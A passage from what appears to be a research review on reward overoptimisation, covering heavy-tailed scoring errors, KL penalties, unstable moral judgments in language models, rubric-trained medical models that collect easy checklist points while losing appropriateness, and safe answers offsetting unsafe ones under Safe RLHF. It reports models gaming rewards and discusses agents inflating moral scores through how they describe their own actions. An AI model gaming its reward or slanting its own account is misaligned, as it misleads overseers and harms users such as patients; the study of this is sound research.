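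| Threshold t | Frequency of extreme answers | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 20 | 0.49 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 0.07 | 5.0 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 0.001 | 5.0 |

If the learned score has a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average score by favouring rare, extreme answers, and the KL divergence this requires shrinks towards zero as the answers become rarer and more extreme. If the true values have a light tail, the extreme scores must be errors, and a policy this close to the starting model is on average no better than that model. If the learned score has a light tail, a small divergence can produce only a small gain. Kwa and colleagues show that if true value and error are also independent, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty makes the true value rise without limit.

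The theorem about heavy tails shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely raise the score and the divergence together.

They also checked two open scoring models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's scores on random text looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, as did the larger model's scores on text written by a chat model. The larger model's scores on random text were harder to classify. A search for strings with unusually high scores found none worth exploiting, because a policy that used the best one in 1 per cent of its answers would have a divergence of 13 and gain less than 0.03 points. This is somewhat reassuring, but the search covered a tiny part of all possible text, and neither model was trained to judge morality.

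Gao and colleagues saw the gold score fall, which is puzzling if scoring models are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true value are not independent, because the features that earn undeserved points may also make answers worse. In their example, the scoring model is accurate about very good and very bad answers but makes large errors about middling ones. Selecting hard for a high score then picks almost entirely middling answers, so true value stops improving however high the score goes.

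Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that true value and error are independent, and conclude that this does not change the kind of effect when both have light tails. That is hard to reconcile with the example, unless their result covers only some forms of dependence. There is less disagreement about heavy-tailed errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which such errors cause overoptimisation, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that as the error's tail becomes heavier relative to the true value's, optimisation goes from useful to useless to harmful.

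The score's errors plausibly depend on how much an answer discloses, because each reassuring phrase in a disclosure needs another detail from the patient's record. If so, the answers with the largest errors reveal the most, and selecting for high scores also selects for harmful disclosures.

### What a KL penalty can and can't do

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a general argument for constraining an agent. It proves, in a simplified model, that a highly capable agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. A sufficiently constrained agent can still use a modest proxy to do better than people do now. The usual constraint is a KL penalty, and the question is whether it improves each step of optimisation or only reduces the number of steps.

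Gao and colleagues trained with penalties of several sizes and found that the gold score at any given divergence was about the same. A larger penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, just as ending the training early would. The proxy score at a given divergence was higher with the penalty, so the gap between proxy and gold was wider. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

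Stopping early helps if training stops near the peak, but the peak is hard to locate without a gold score. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares KL-penalised training with a method that rewards variety. Well-tuned runs with the penalty stayed close to the starting model. Without the penalty, a 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimised severely at divergences that 1-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models reached without immediate collapse. A divergence limit that is safe for one model may therefore be unsafe for another in the same family.

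Reported divergence can also be hard to interpret. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracks a model during training on legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45, its proxy reward rose and its accuracy fell from 50 to 33 per cent, while the reported divergence stayed below 0.01. If that figure covered whole answers, accuracy could not have changed by more than about 8 percentage points between those steps. It is more likely an average per word or word fragment. The accuracy figures come from only 84 questions, but the decline was real. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 points, and the answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

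A penalty can also be too strong. Raychev and colleagues tried five penalty strengths with one of their non-reasoning judges. The weakest gave the highest peak gold rating, over 1,100, compared with about 360 for the strongest. They did not test weaker penalties, so the best setting could be weaker still.

### A fixed penalty against an optimised score

The experiments with gold models optimise a single score with no rule penalty, but their results are still relevant to how much real good it takes to offset a violation. In best-of-n, the proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, while the slope of the gold curve falls steadily to zero at the peak. Halfway to the peak, an extra point of proxy score therefore yields about half the real improvement it did at the start, and at the peak it yields none. An agent maximising the blended objective would still accept a violation for slightly more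 than λ proxy points. If a designer sets λ by looking at the starting model's answers, the real improvement needed to offset a violation will therefore shrink as optimisation proceeds.

Undeserved points don't necessarily make violations more common, because they cancel out if rule-keeping answers can get them too. The effect depends on how extreme the scores of rule-breaking answers can get compared with those of rule-keeping ones.

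Suppose a tenth of an assistant's draft answers break a rule, the penalty is 5, and moral scores average zero for both kinds of answer. Task rewards are equal. The moral scores of rule-keeping answers have a normal distribution with a spread (standard deviation) of 2. An optimiser keeps only answers whose total, after the penalty, exceeds some threshold. The table shows what share of the surviving answers break the rule, depending on the spread of the rule-breaking answers' scores:

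| Total required | Rule-breaking share, spread of 2 | Rule-breaking share, spread of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 10% | 10% |
| 6 | under 0.001% | 1% |
| 10 | under 0.001% | 10% |
| 12 | under 0.001% | 45% |

If scores for rule-breaking and rule-following answers have equal spreads, harder optimisation makes violations vanish, because a rule-breaking answer needs an extra 5 points where extra points are hardest to find. With a wider spread on rule-breaking answers, violations first become rarer and then become the majority. A scoring model could easily have this wider spread if it saw few rule-breaking answers in training and makes larger errors on them.

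The second pattern could mislead a developer who tested this assistant by picking the best of 60,000 answers. Violations would fall from 10 per cent of cases to only a few per cent, and the developer might conclude that the penalty was working. Reinforcement learning can optimise the score further than that. The threshold of 12 corresponds to a divergence of about 20, twice what Gao and colleagues reached with best-of-n.

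When scores have heavy tails, a fixed penalty has less effect as the threshold for selection rises, even if both kinds of answer have the same distribution of scores before the penalty. If 10 per cent of answers break a rule and lose 5 points, and the chance of exceeding a score t before the penalty is 1/t³ for both kinds, rule-breaking answers make up 3 per cent of those with totals above 10 and 9 per cent of those above 100. They make up nearly 10 per cent of those above 1,000, because 5 points hardly affect which answers score that high.

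The policy in Kwa and colleagues' theorem could keep the rule penalty small in the same way that it keeps the KL penalty small, by misbehaving only rarely, because both penalties are averaged over all its answers. If it gives an answer scoring above 1,000 once in 200 times and each such answer breaks a rule, it gains at least 5 points on average and loses 0.025 to the rule penalty. Kwa and colleagues measured scores that were roughly normally distributed, which suggests that current scoring models don't usually fail this way. The more likely danger is that a scoring model makes larger or more favourable errors about answers that break rules.

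## Are learned moral judgments easy to inflate?

The experiments with gold models used scores for helpfulness or general quality, but models of moral judgment don't look any more robust. Their verdicts often change when someone retells a case without changing its facts, so an agent could raise its moral score without behaving better. It is less clear whether training would teach an agent to do this, because hardly anyone has tested it.

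### Early models of moral judgment

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples for testing how well language models predict ordinary moral judgments. The examples cover justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday moral intuition, and are limited to clear cases. The longer stories come from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong, and each story needed at least 100 votes and 95 per cent agreement to be included.

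"Aligning AI With Shared Human Values" tested language models on an ordinary set of examples and on a harder set, filtered to remove superficial cues to the right answer. The best model averaged 71.0 per cent on the ordinary set and 47.9 per cent on the harder one, where guessing would give 24.2 per cent. On everyday moral intuition, where guessing gives 50 per cent, one of the smaller models fell from 86.5 to 48.7 per cent. This kind of filtering favours examples that models get wrong, which explains part of the drop. Even so, the smaller model probably owed much of its higher score to spotting cues rather than to moral knowledge.

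For the well-being examples, Hendrycks and colleagues trained models to score how pleasant a situation would be, using the same Bradley-Terry formula that usually produces M. One model gave "My cup is half full" a score of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" a score of −1.7. Under the formula, that 1.9-point gap predicts that 87 per cent of people would prefer the half-full cup. The model also scored winning $100,000 higher than winning $101,101, and the death of everyone on Earth higher than a severe car accident.

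Those scores measure pleasantness rather than morality, and the models date from 2020. Current models would probably do much better. Researchers still use the data. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), for example, draws on both ETHICS and a larger collection called Commonsense Norm Bank.

Norm Bank is a collection of 1.7 million judgments by crowdworkers, built for Delphi, a model that answers questions about the ethics of everyday situations. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) describes how Delphi's developers assembled it from existing datasets, including part of ETHICS. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replies that nobody had shown the situations in Norm Bank to be a good sample of those that call for moral judgment. It also objects that the data mixed moral judgments with other kinds. For example, Delphi called drinking soy milk with a soy allergy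 "bad", which is medical advice. If a learned moral score mixes different kinds of judgment in the same way, an agent could offset a harm to one person with points for prudence or good manners.

### How far verdicts move when the facts stay the same

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) report the largest recent test on everyday cases. They took 2,939 dilemmas from the same kind of Reddit forum and had one language model rewrite each in 11 ways. Some rewrites changed trivial details, such as the weather. Others retold the story from a different point of view or added a persuasive line such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here". Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them kept the core conflict.

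Four models from 2024 and 2025 then decided who was at fault. On a smaller sample, the researchers left the story alone and changed how they asked for the verdict:

| What changed | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same question again) | 8.3% |
| Trivial edits | 7.5% |
| A persuasive line | 10.8% |
| Point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict instead of after | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved out of the user's message | 22.5% |
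| Free-form advice instead of a set of verdicts | 55.0% |

Trivial edits therefore flipped verdicts no more often than asking again did. Changing the point of view flipped them much more often, but the instructions to the models also changed to suit the new format, which may account for some of the flips. The figure for free-form advice is the least reliable, because another model had to infer the verdict from each piece of advice, and human annotators often disagreed about which verdict was implied.

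The flips were most common when a model's verdicts on the original story already varied. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found a similar split between hard and easy cases. In dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed nearly all the apparent preferences of a small model from 2023. In scenarios without a dilemma, models stayed accurate however the question was put.

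Newer models still have this problem. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten models, including several from this year, on 20 dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. A yes-or-no answer combines a verdict with a particular word and that word's place in the order of options. Huang separated these by asking whether the model approved or opposed, swapping the order of "yes" and "no", and replacing both words with neutral labels.

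With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse an action when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". About 70 of those points came from the word and 21 from its position, though Huang notes that the estimate rests on incomplete data. Turning reasoning on removed most of the effect. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on the same test, but with neutral labels it strongly preferred affirmative verdicts, regardless of what it was affirming. A developer who only swapped the questions around would have ranked it among the most reliable models.

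Ratings on a scale were more stable than yes-or-no answers. When Huang asked for the same judgment in 24 equivalent ways, the typical spread was 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. A learned moral score is also a number on a scale, so the yes-or-no results probably overstate how unstable it would be.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) cites studies in which human moral judgments also shifted with the order and wording of scenarios, and says it is unsettled whether models shift more. The answer may depend on which effect is measured, since Huang reports that earlier work found the yes-no bias in models to be far larger than anything comparable in people.

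### Which of these changes an agent could use

An agent can raise its moral score only through things it controls. The designer controls the order of the options, the labels and the position of the instructions, and can hold them constant or average over them. If they are the same for every answer, they may make the score less accurate, but the agent can't use them to raise it.

If the scoring model reads the agent's own account of what it did, the agent controls the point of view, the emphasis and how vividly it describes the people it helped. The point-of-view result therefore matters more here than the larger effect of asking for free-form advice.

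Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested how emphasis affects models' judgments when a person could do good by breaking a moral rule. They added a sentence spelling out the benefit of breaking the rule, described the suffering it would relieve, or replaced a stranger with someone close. They averaged each model's answers over three ways of asking and both orders of the options, so question format does not explain the results. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

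A shift in that direction would help an agent offset a penalty, but the average effect is small. In Bradley-Terry terms, a rise from 25 to 35 per cent is about half a point, which would rarely offset a λ of 3 or 5. The third change also alters the facts, since most people think they owe more to their family than to strangers.

In Sauter and Schirmer's survey of 132 people, willingness to break the rule also rose, by 8 points when the benefit was explicit, 11 when the suffering was vivid and 12 when the person was close. A scoring model that learned from human judgments would predict people accurately if it reproduced these shifts. But if a vivid description of the same suffering should carry no extra moral weight, the points added for it are spurious even when human judges award them. New judges who read the agent's own account could make the same mistake, so they should read a plain account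 instead.

A designer could also give the scoring model a plain account of the agent's decision. Huang had models state their decisions in free text and then used a separate model to record which course each had chosen. Two recording models from different companies agreed in 99.3 per cent of cases and never recorded opposite choices. That is encouraging, but Huang's models had no incentive to mislead the recording model, whereas an agent whose reward depended on the record would.

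### Unstable judgments and exploited ones

In all of these studies, researchers chose the changes and counted how often verdicts moved. The results show that some points are easy to gain, but not that an optimiser finds them. The flip rate is also a poor guide to how many such points are available.

A flip rate can understate the problem. Suppose rewording an answer changes its moral score by a random amount, normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. A study that tried one rewording per answer would find no bias on average. But an agent that can try 20 wordings of a disclosure and keep the best gains about 1.9 points on average. Reinforcement learning can raise scores further, because a style that scores well on one question can also score well on thousands of others.

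Counting flipped verdicts can also exaggerate the problem, because a tiny change in score is enough to flip a close case. Points gained through wording also cancel out if a refusal can gain the same points. But a refusal with only five possible wordings gains about 1.2 points, which leaves the disclosure 0.7 points ahead.

### What happens when a model trains against a moral judge

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing exploitation. The goal was to improve a small language model's moral judgment by rewarding good arguments. The 156 dilemmas came from four nineteenth-century novels, and a logic program checked that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight answers from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. The same model then compared every pair of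 answers in both orders, and training reinforced the winning answers.

Before training, the judge's choices matched human ratings reasonably well. On human-written arguments, it picked the one that people rated higher in 78.5 per cent of the pairs where it gave the same answer regardless of the order in which the arguments were presented, and in 93.3 per cent where human preference was strongest.

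The trained model then took three outside tests. The results were mixed:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Hedged or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became firmer and more consistent but no better at judging. Its answers used more language of obligation, the feature the reward favoured most. The training objective penalised answers that were longer than others to the same question, but answers grew from 780 words to 1,078 because all eight answers to a question could lengthen together.

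A developer who used only the order-swapping test would have concluded that training had made the model's moral judgment more reliable. A moral score that passes a test for passive instability can still be exploited, and training may improve the test result while judgment gets worse.

But the evidence is limited. The reward measured the quality of an argument rather than the morality of an action, and there was no rule penalty to offset. The loss on fables was only 3 points. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained each version of the model once, and no human rated what the trained model wrote. They therefore did not show the kind of overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

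Other experiments have trained agents on moral scores without a check that could reveal inflation. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) describes agents that played a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. Their reward was the game's payoff plus half of a 0-to-4 score from a language model that judged their moral reasoning. This is close to T + M, but nobody had compared the judge's scores with human moral judgments. *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024) reports on five models, each trained with rewards from a classifier for one moral value. The same classifiers then scored the models on new questions, so a model that had learned to exploit its classifier would still have scored well.

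*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) avoids the problem by rewarding an agent with people's own ratings of a fixed list of actions. The agent has no scoring model to exploit, but the method works only when people can rate every action in advance. The text games in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) allow a similar independent check because annotators labelled the moral content of the actions beforehand.

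There appears to be no published experiment in which an agent was trained to raise a learned moral score and independent raters then judged whether its conduct had improved. The evidence that training inflates scores comes from other kinds of score, including those based on rubrics, or checklists of criteria, used to train models. To test this for morality, researchers could train one agent at several strengths of optimisation, with a penalty for breaking rules, and show a human panel plain descriptions of what it did at each strength. If the moral score and the number of violations rose together while the panel's ratings did not, the agent would be offsetting its penalties with an inflated moral score.

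## Have trained models been seen making up for failures with easier points?

Yes, trained models have done this, though not yet with a moral score in the strict sense. The closest evidence comes from two kinds of training. Models trained on checklists lost the points that mattered most and collected easier ones instead. In safety training that limited average harm, very safe answers kept the average low enough to allow unsafe ones. Neither case involves a learned moral score, because the checklists measure an answer's quality and the harm scores measure how dangerous it is. But both kinds of training add up points much as the blended objective does, so both allow offsets.

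### Medical advice marked by checklist

Developers use checklists, also called rubrics, to train models on questions that have no single correct answer. A language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion. The reward is usually a weighted sum, in which each criterion met adds a fixed number of points.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives an example of such a checklist. A user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and asks what the cause could be. The checklist has 32 criteria worth 233 points in all. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 points. Stating that the pains came after a car accident earns 8, although the user already said so.

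The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on medical questions with checklists like this one. They then measured coverage and appropriateness, each out of 100. Coverage, which serves as the proxy score, is the model's score on separate medical questions, each with its own checklist. Appropriateness, which serves as the gold score, is based on criteria that physicians agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text.

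Over three training runs, average coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a model twice the size, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the decline came early. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's training, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

One test user wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

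Two judge models also compared pairs of answers without a checklist. Both preferred the untrained model's answers, one in 66 per cent of the pairs where it chose consistently and the other in 94 per cent. A developer could not have seen this from coverage alone.

### Why the easy points win

In a weighted sum, the reward for meeting a criterion doesn't depend on how hard it is to meet. If the model meets a criterion of weight w with probability p, and the weights add up to W, that criterion contributes wp/W to the expected reward. In the car accident example, raising p by 0.5 adds an expected 5 of the 233 points for the warning signs, which takes medical judgment, and 4 for restating the accident, which takes one sentence.

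This is an argument about what the reward favours, and it doesn't prove that training will end up there. But it makes a prediction that the researchers could test before training anything. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases, edited them in one way at a time, and recorded how the reward changed on a 100-point scale:

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item from the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 |
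| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 |

Deleting the key advice lowered the score by less than a harmless paraphrase raised it, so the loss is close to noise. If the effects add, an answer that drops its key advice and names one more item would score 6.4 points higher. The model doesn't need a clever trick to exploit this, because language models are already good at mentioning things.

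If an answer could contain both the easy points and the key advice, the easy points would give no advantage to answers that omit the advice. Such answers seem to exist. When the researchers trained the same model to imitate example answers from a related dataset, each chosen from six for its checklist score, its appropriateness rose to 66.3 and its coverage also rose. Reinforcement learning didn't produce these answers, which fits the case in which effort is limited and raising the score is easier than complying.

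### Length, judges and KL penalties

The trained model wrote about four times as much as the untrained one, so length is an obvious suspect. The researchers tested this and several other explanations while leaving the criteria and the weighted sum in place:

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
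| Half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Triple weight on critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Moderate KL penalty | 27.7 | 27.9 | 12,300 |
| Strong KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |

Shorter answers were hardly more appropriate. They were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this result alone doesn't rule out length as the problem. Stronger evidence against length is that a different reward, described below, produced 9,800-character answers that scored nearly 10 points higher than these shorter ones.

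The strong KL penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but largely by preventing the model from learning. The moderate penalty eliminated most of the gain in coverage and prevented almost none of the loss in appropriateness.

Tripling the weight on critical criteria, the closest equivalent to raising λ in these experiments, didn't help. One possible reason is that a criterion can check whether an answer mentions a referral but not whether an anxious reader would notice it. A higher weight would then increase the reward for mentioning the referral but not for making it easy to notice.

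Scores fell under every judge, but by different amounts. They fell by 28 points under the main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and from 33.7 to 14.4 under GPT-5.6-luna, which scored everything lower. They fell by only 8 points under a judge from the same family as the one used in training, so a developer who evaluates with a model closely related to the training judge may underestimate the loss.

### Paying only for complete groups

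The paper's remedy is to award points for groups of criteria instead of individual ones. A language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups and rewrites each group as a short description. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets all of the group's criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. The car accident checklist becomes four groups: emergency recognition (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20).

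This changes how much an isolated easy point adds to the reward. Suppose a group has four criteria of equal weight, and the model meets each independently. If it meets each of the other three half the time, improving on the fourth adds half as much reward as it would under the weighted sum, because the group is usually incomplete anyway. If it meets each of the other three 90 per cent of the time, the same improvement adds 2.9 times as much as it would under the weighted sum. The model therefore gains more from completing a nearly complete group than from meeting scattered criteria.

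With this reward, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 35.0 on coverage and 36.8 on appropriateness, both higher than with the weighted sum. The larger model scored 45.8 on appropriateness, compared with 29.5. The smaller model's answer to "My baby has a fever" was half as long as before and met both of the physicians' criteria.

To separate the effect of grouping from the effect of rewriting, the researchers also grouped the original criteria word for word. Appropriateness was 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Two softer versions did about as well as the full remedy. One gave partial credit for each group and scored 36.3. The other had the judge read the whole checklist and give a single mark from 1 to 10, and it scored 36.7. Requiring every criterion in a group to hold is therefore probably not essential. None of these rewards lets a single criterion earn points by itself.

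The edits to the untrained model's answers help explain the improvement. When the original criteria were grouped without rewording, naming an item no longer raised the score. With the rewritten groups, recommending a needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points. But deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 2.2 points, probably because many answers had already failed the group containing that advice and could lose no more points for it.

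The remedy also lets points from one group make up for failure in another, because the groups' points are still added together. An answer to the car accident question that fails on emergency recognition but succeeds on everything else earns 174 of 233 points (75 per cent), unless the designer adds a gate that removes the other points when an essential group fails.

The appropriateness score also stayed 17 points below the untrained model's. When judging without a checklist, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the model trained on groups over the untrained one in about two thirds of the decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in 80 per cent.

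All of these judges are language models, not doctors. On a measure of agreement from 0 to 1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched physicians' verdicts at 0.62, close to the 0.65 that physicians reached with one another. For complex responses, its agreement with physicians was 0.45, and physicians' agreement with one another was 0.57. The same judge scored every method, so its errors affect comparisons between methods less than they affect estimates of how good any answer was.

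### What the checklist leaves out

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation for the same pattern. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they argue that checklists omit much of what makes an answer bad. It is easy to list the facts and warnings an answer should contain, but much harder to list every way it could mislead, ramble or overstate.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a fairly reliable judge, then had three of the strongest models available at the time compare it with the untrained model. When these three judges had the checklist, they preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of the questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent.

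The judges without the checklist also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, and the checklists mostly rewarded completeness. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted nearly 13,000 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of the first kind that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while its result on the second kind fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

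They describe this evidence as correlational. They did not add the missing criteria and retrain, and they trained each version of the model only once.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites this work and attributes the problem to the weighted sum instead. Its own results suggest that both explanations are partly right. In one set of runs, the researchers added a single criterion to every checklist, asking whether the answer addresses the question, stays in scope and suits the person asking. The table gives appropriateness with and without it, for a model that scored 54.1 before training:

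| How the points combine | Original checklist | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Rewritten groups | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| One overall mark | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them or adding to the checklist gained 8.9 points. Adding one criterion while keeping the weighted sum gained 8.2 points. Since each change helped without the other, neither the omissions nor the weighted sum can be the whole explanation. The two changes together gained 17 points, nearly as much as their separate gains combined.

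The added criterion may make omissions look more important than they are. It requires almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so the model was partly trained for the test. It also carried as much weight as an average group, between a sixth and a third of the total.

Another of the paper's experiments, however, is evidence against the weighted sum being the cause of the remaining loss. The researchers put every criterion into one group, so no other group could make up for a failure. Appropriateness was 36.9, almost the same as with several groups. It should have been much higher if offsets between groups explained why it stayed so far below 54.1. The result isn't decisive, because all the sampled answers earned the same reward on about two thirds of the questions, so the model had little to learn from those questions.

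Training with a weighted sum doesn't always do harm. On a common set of quality criteria, it lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The medical checklists gave substantial credit for naming an item without discussing it, and the writing checklists gave no detectable credit, which fits the idea that easy points are the problem. But the science checklists didn't reward naming either, and science still got worse. The science answers seem to have become less appropriate because the model added correct material that nobody had asked for.

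For an agent with rule penalties, the two explanations need different repairs. If a weighted sum lets easy points outweigh a failure that the designer has listed, combining the points differently can help. If the designer never listed the failure, there is no penalty to offset, and the agent keeps the points. Much of the damage in these experiments may come from unlisted failures, because an answer can include the right referral and still make it easy to miss.

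Grouping criteria also makes the judge's task harder. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave credit that all three stronger judges refused. In about a third of them, the criterion required two things and the training judge accepted one. A group of eight criteria gives the judge more requirements to miss, so a careless judge could again let the criteria a model meets make up for those it fails.

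A weak judge also makes the points less trustworthy as training goes on. With a cheaper judge, the three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39 per cent of the medical points newly earned near the start of training and 65 per cent of those near the end. With the more reliable judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent.

### Very safe answers that cover for unsafe ones

In the checklist experiments, a model makes up for a failure within one answer, but a limit on average harm lets it do so across answers. The best-known example of such a limit is Safe RLHF, a 2023 method with two learned scores, one for helpfulness and one for harm. The harm score is called a cost, and an answer counts as safe if its cost is zero or less. Training makes answers as helpful as possible while keeping the average cost below a limit.

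*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "safety compensation" for the problem of safe answers offsetting unsafe ones in an average. In its example, a model gives one answer with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average of −2.5 satisfies a limit of zero, although the second answer is unsafe.

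The offset works through λ, the weight Safe RLHF puts on cost. Safe RLHF subtracts λ times the cost from each answer's helpfulness. During training, it raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers λ when the average is below it. Suppose the best safe answer to a question has a cost of −1, and the unsafe answer is 4 points more helpful but has a cost 6 points higher. The unsafe answer then scores higher whenever λ is below 0.67. The very safe answer to the other question keeps the average cost below zero, so λ falls and nothing raises it again.

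Peng and colleagues saw this in training. They started with a model whose average cost on a chosen set of questions was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with Safe RLHF did not make it safer. In other runs, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe near the end of training.

### Giving no credit for extra safety

Their remedy replaces each answer's cost with max(cost, 0), so an unsafe answer keeps its cost and a safe answer counts as zero, however safe it is. In the example, the costs become 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Because this average is above zero, λ rises, and once it passes 0.8, the safe answer to the second question scores higher than the unsafe one. The average adjusted cost can reach zero only if the model has zero probability of giving an unsafe answer.

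The method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), also never lowers λ, though it stops raising λ at a fixed maximum. Training rewards safe answers only for helpfulness, so the model gains nothing by making a harmless answer more cautious. For unsafe answers, training balances helpfulness against cost.

The researchers compared the two methods on two small language models. They evaluated one set of test answers with the cost model from training and another with GPT-4o. The second set came mostly from deliberately difficult prompts, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable.

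| Model and training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

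A model can meet a limit on average cost and still give many unsafe answers. The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost almost 7 points below the limit, yet nearly a quarter of its answers were unsafe.

RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers in every comparison with Safe RLHF, and the cost model's companion score for helpfulness rose slightly. It is less clear how much of this comes from max(cost, 0). The Llama runs also used a learning rate two and a half times as high for RePO, and RePO's λ could not fall. The much lower average cost suggests that RePO optimized more strongly for safety. The Alpaca result is better evidence for the effect of max(cost, 0) itself, because the two averages are close and RePO still produced fewer than half as many unsafe answers by the cost model's count.

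RePO prevents surplus safety in some answers from offsetting harm in others, but helpfulness can still offset harm within a single answer. Unlike a fixed penalty, RePO subtracts only 0.1λ from the score of an answer with a cost of 0.1, so a small gain in helpfulness can outweigh a slight breach. If a learned moral score replaced helpfulness, max(cost, 0) would therefore stop safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones, but a higher moral score could still offset a breach in the same answer.

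### Later work on average limits

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar formula, but it averages the costs first and applies the penalty only if the average exceeds the limit. Safe answers can therefore still offset unsafe ones. For example, costs of −10 and 5 average −2.5, so with a limit of zero there would be no penalty.

Their own cost scores run from 0 to 1, which makes this kind of offset harder. If the limit on average cost were 0.1, it would take nine perfectly safe answers to offset one with a cost of 1. Safe RLHF's costs have no lower bound, so a single extremely safe answer could offset many unsafe ones.

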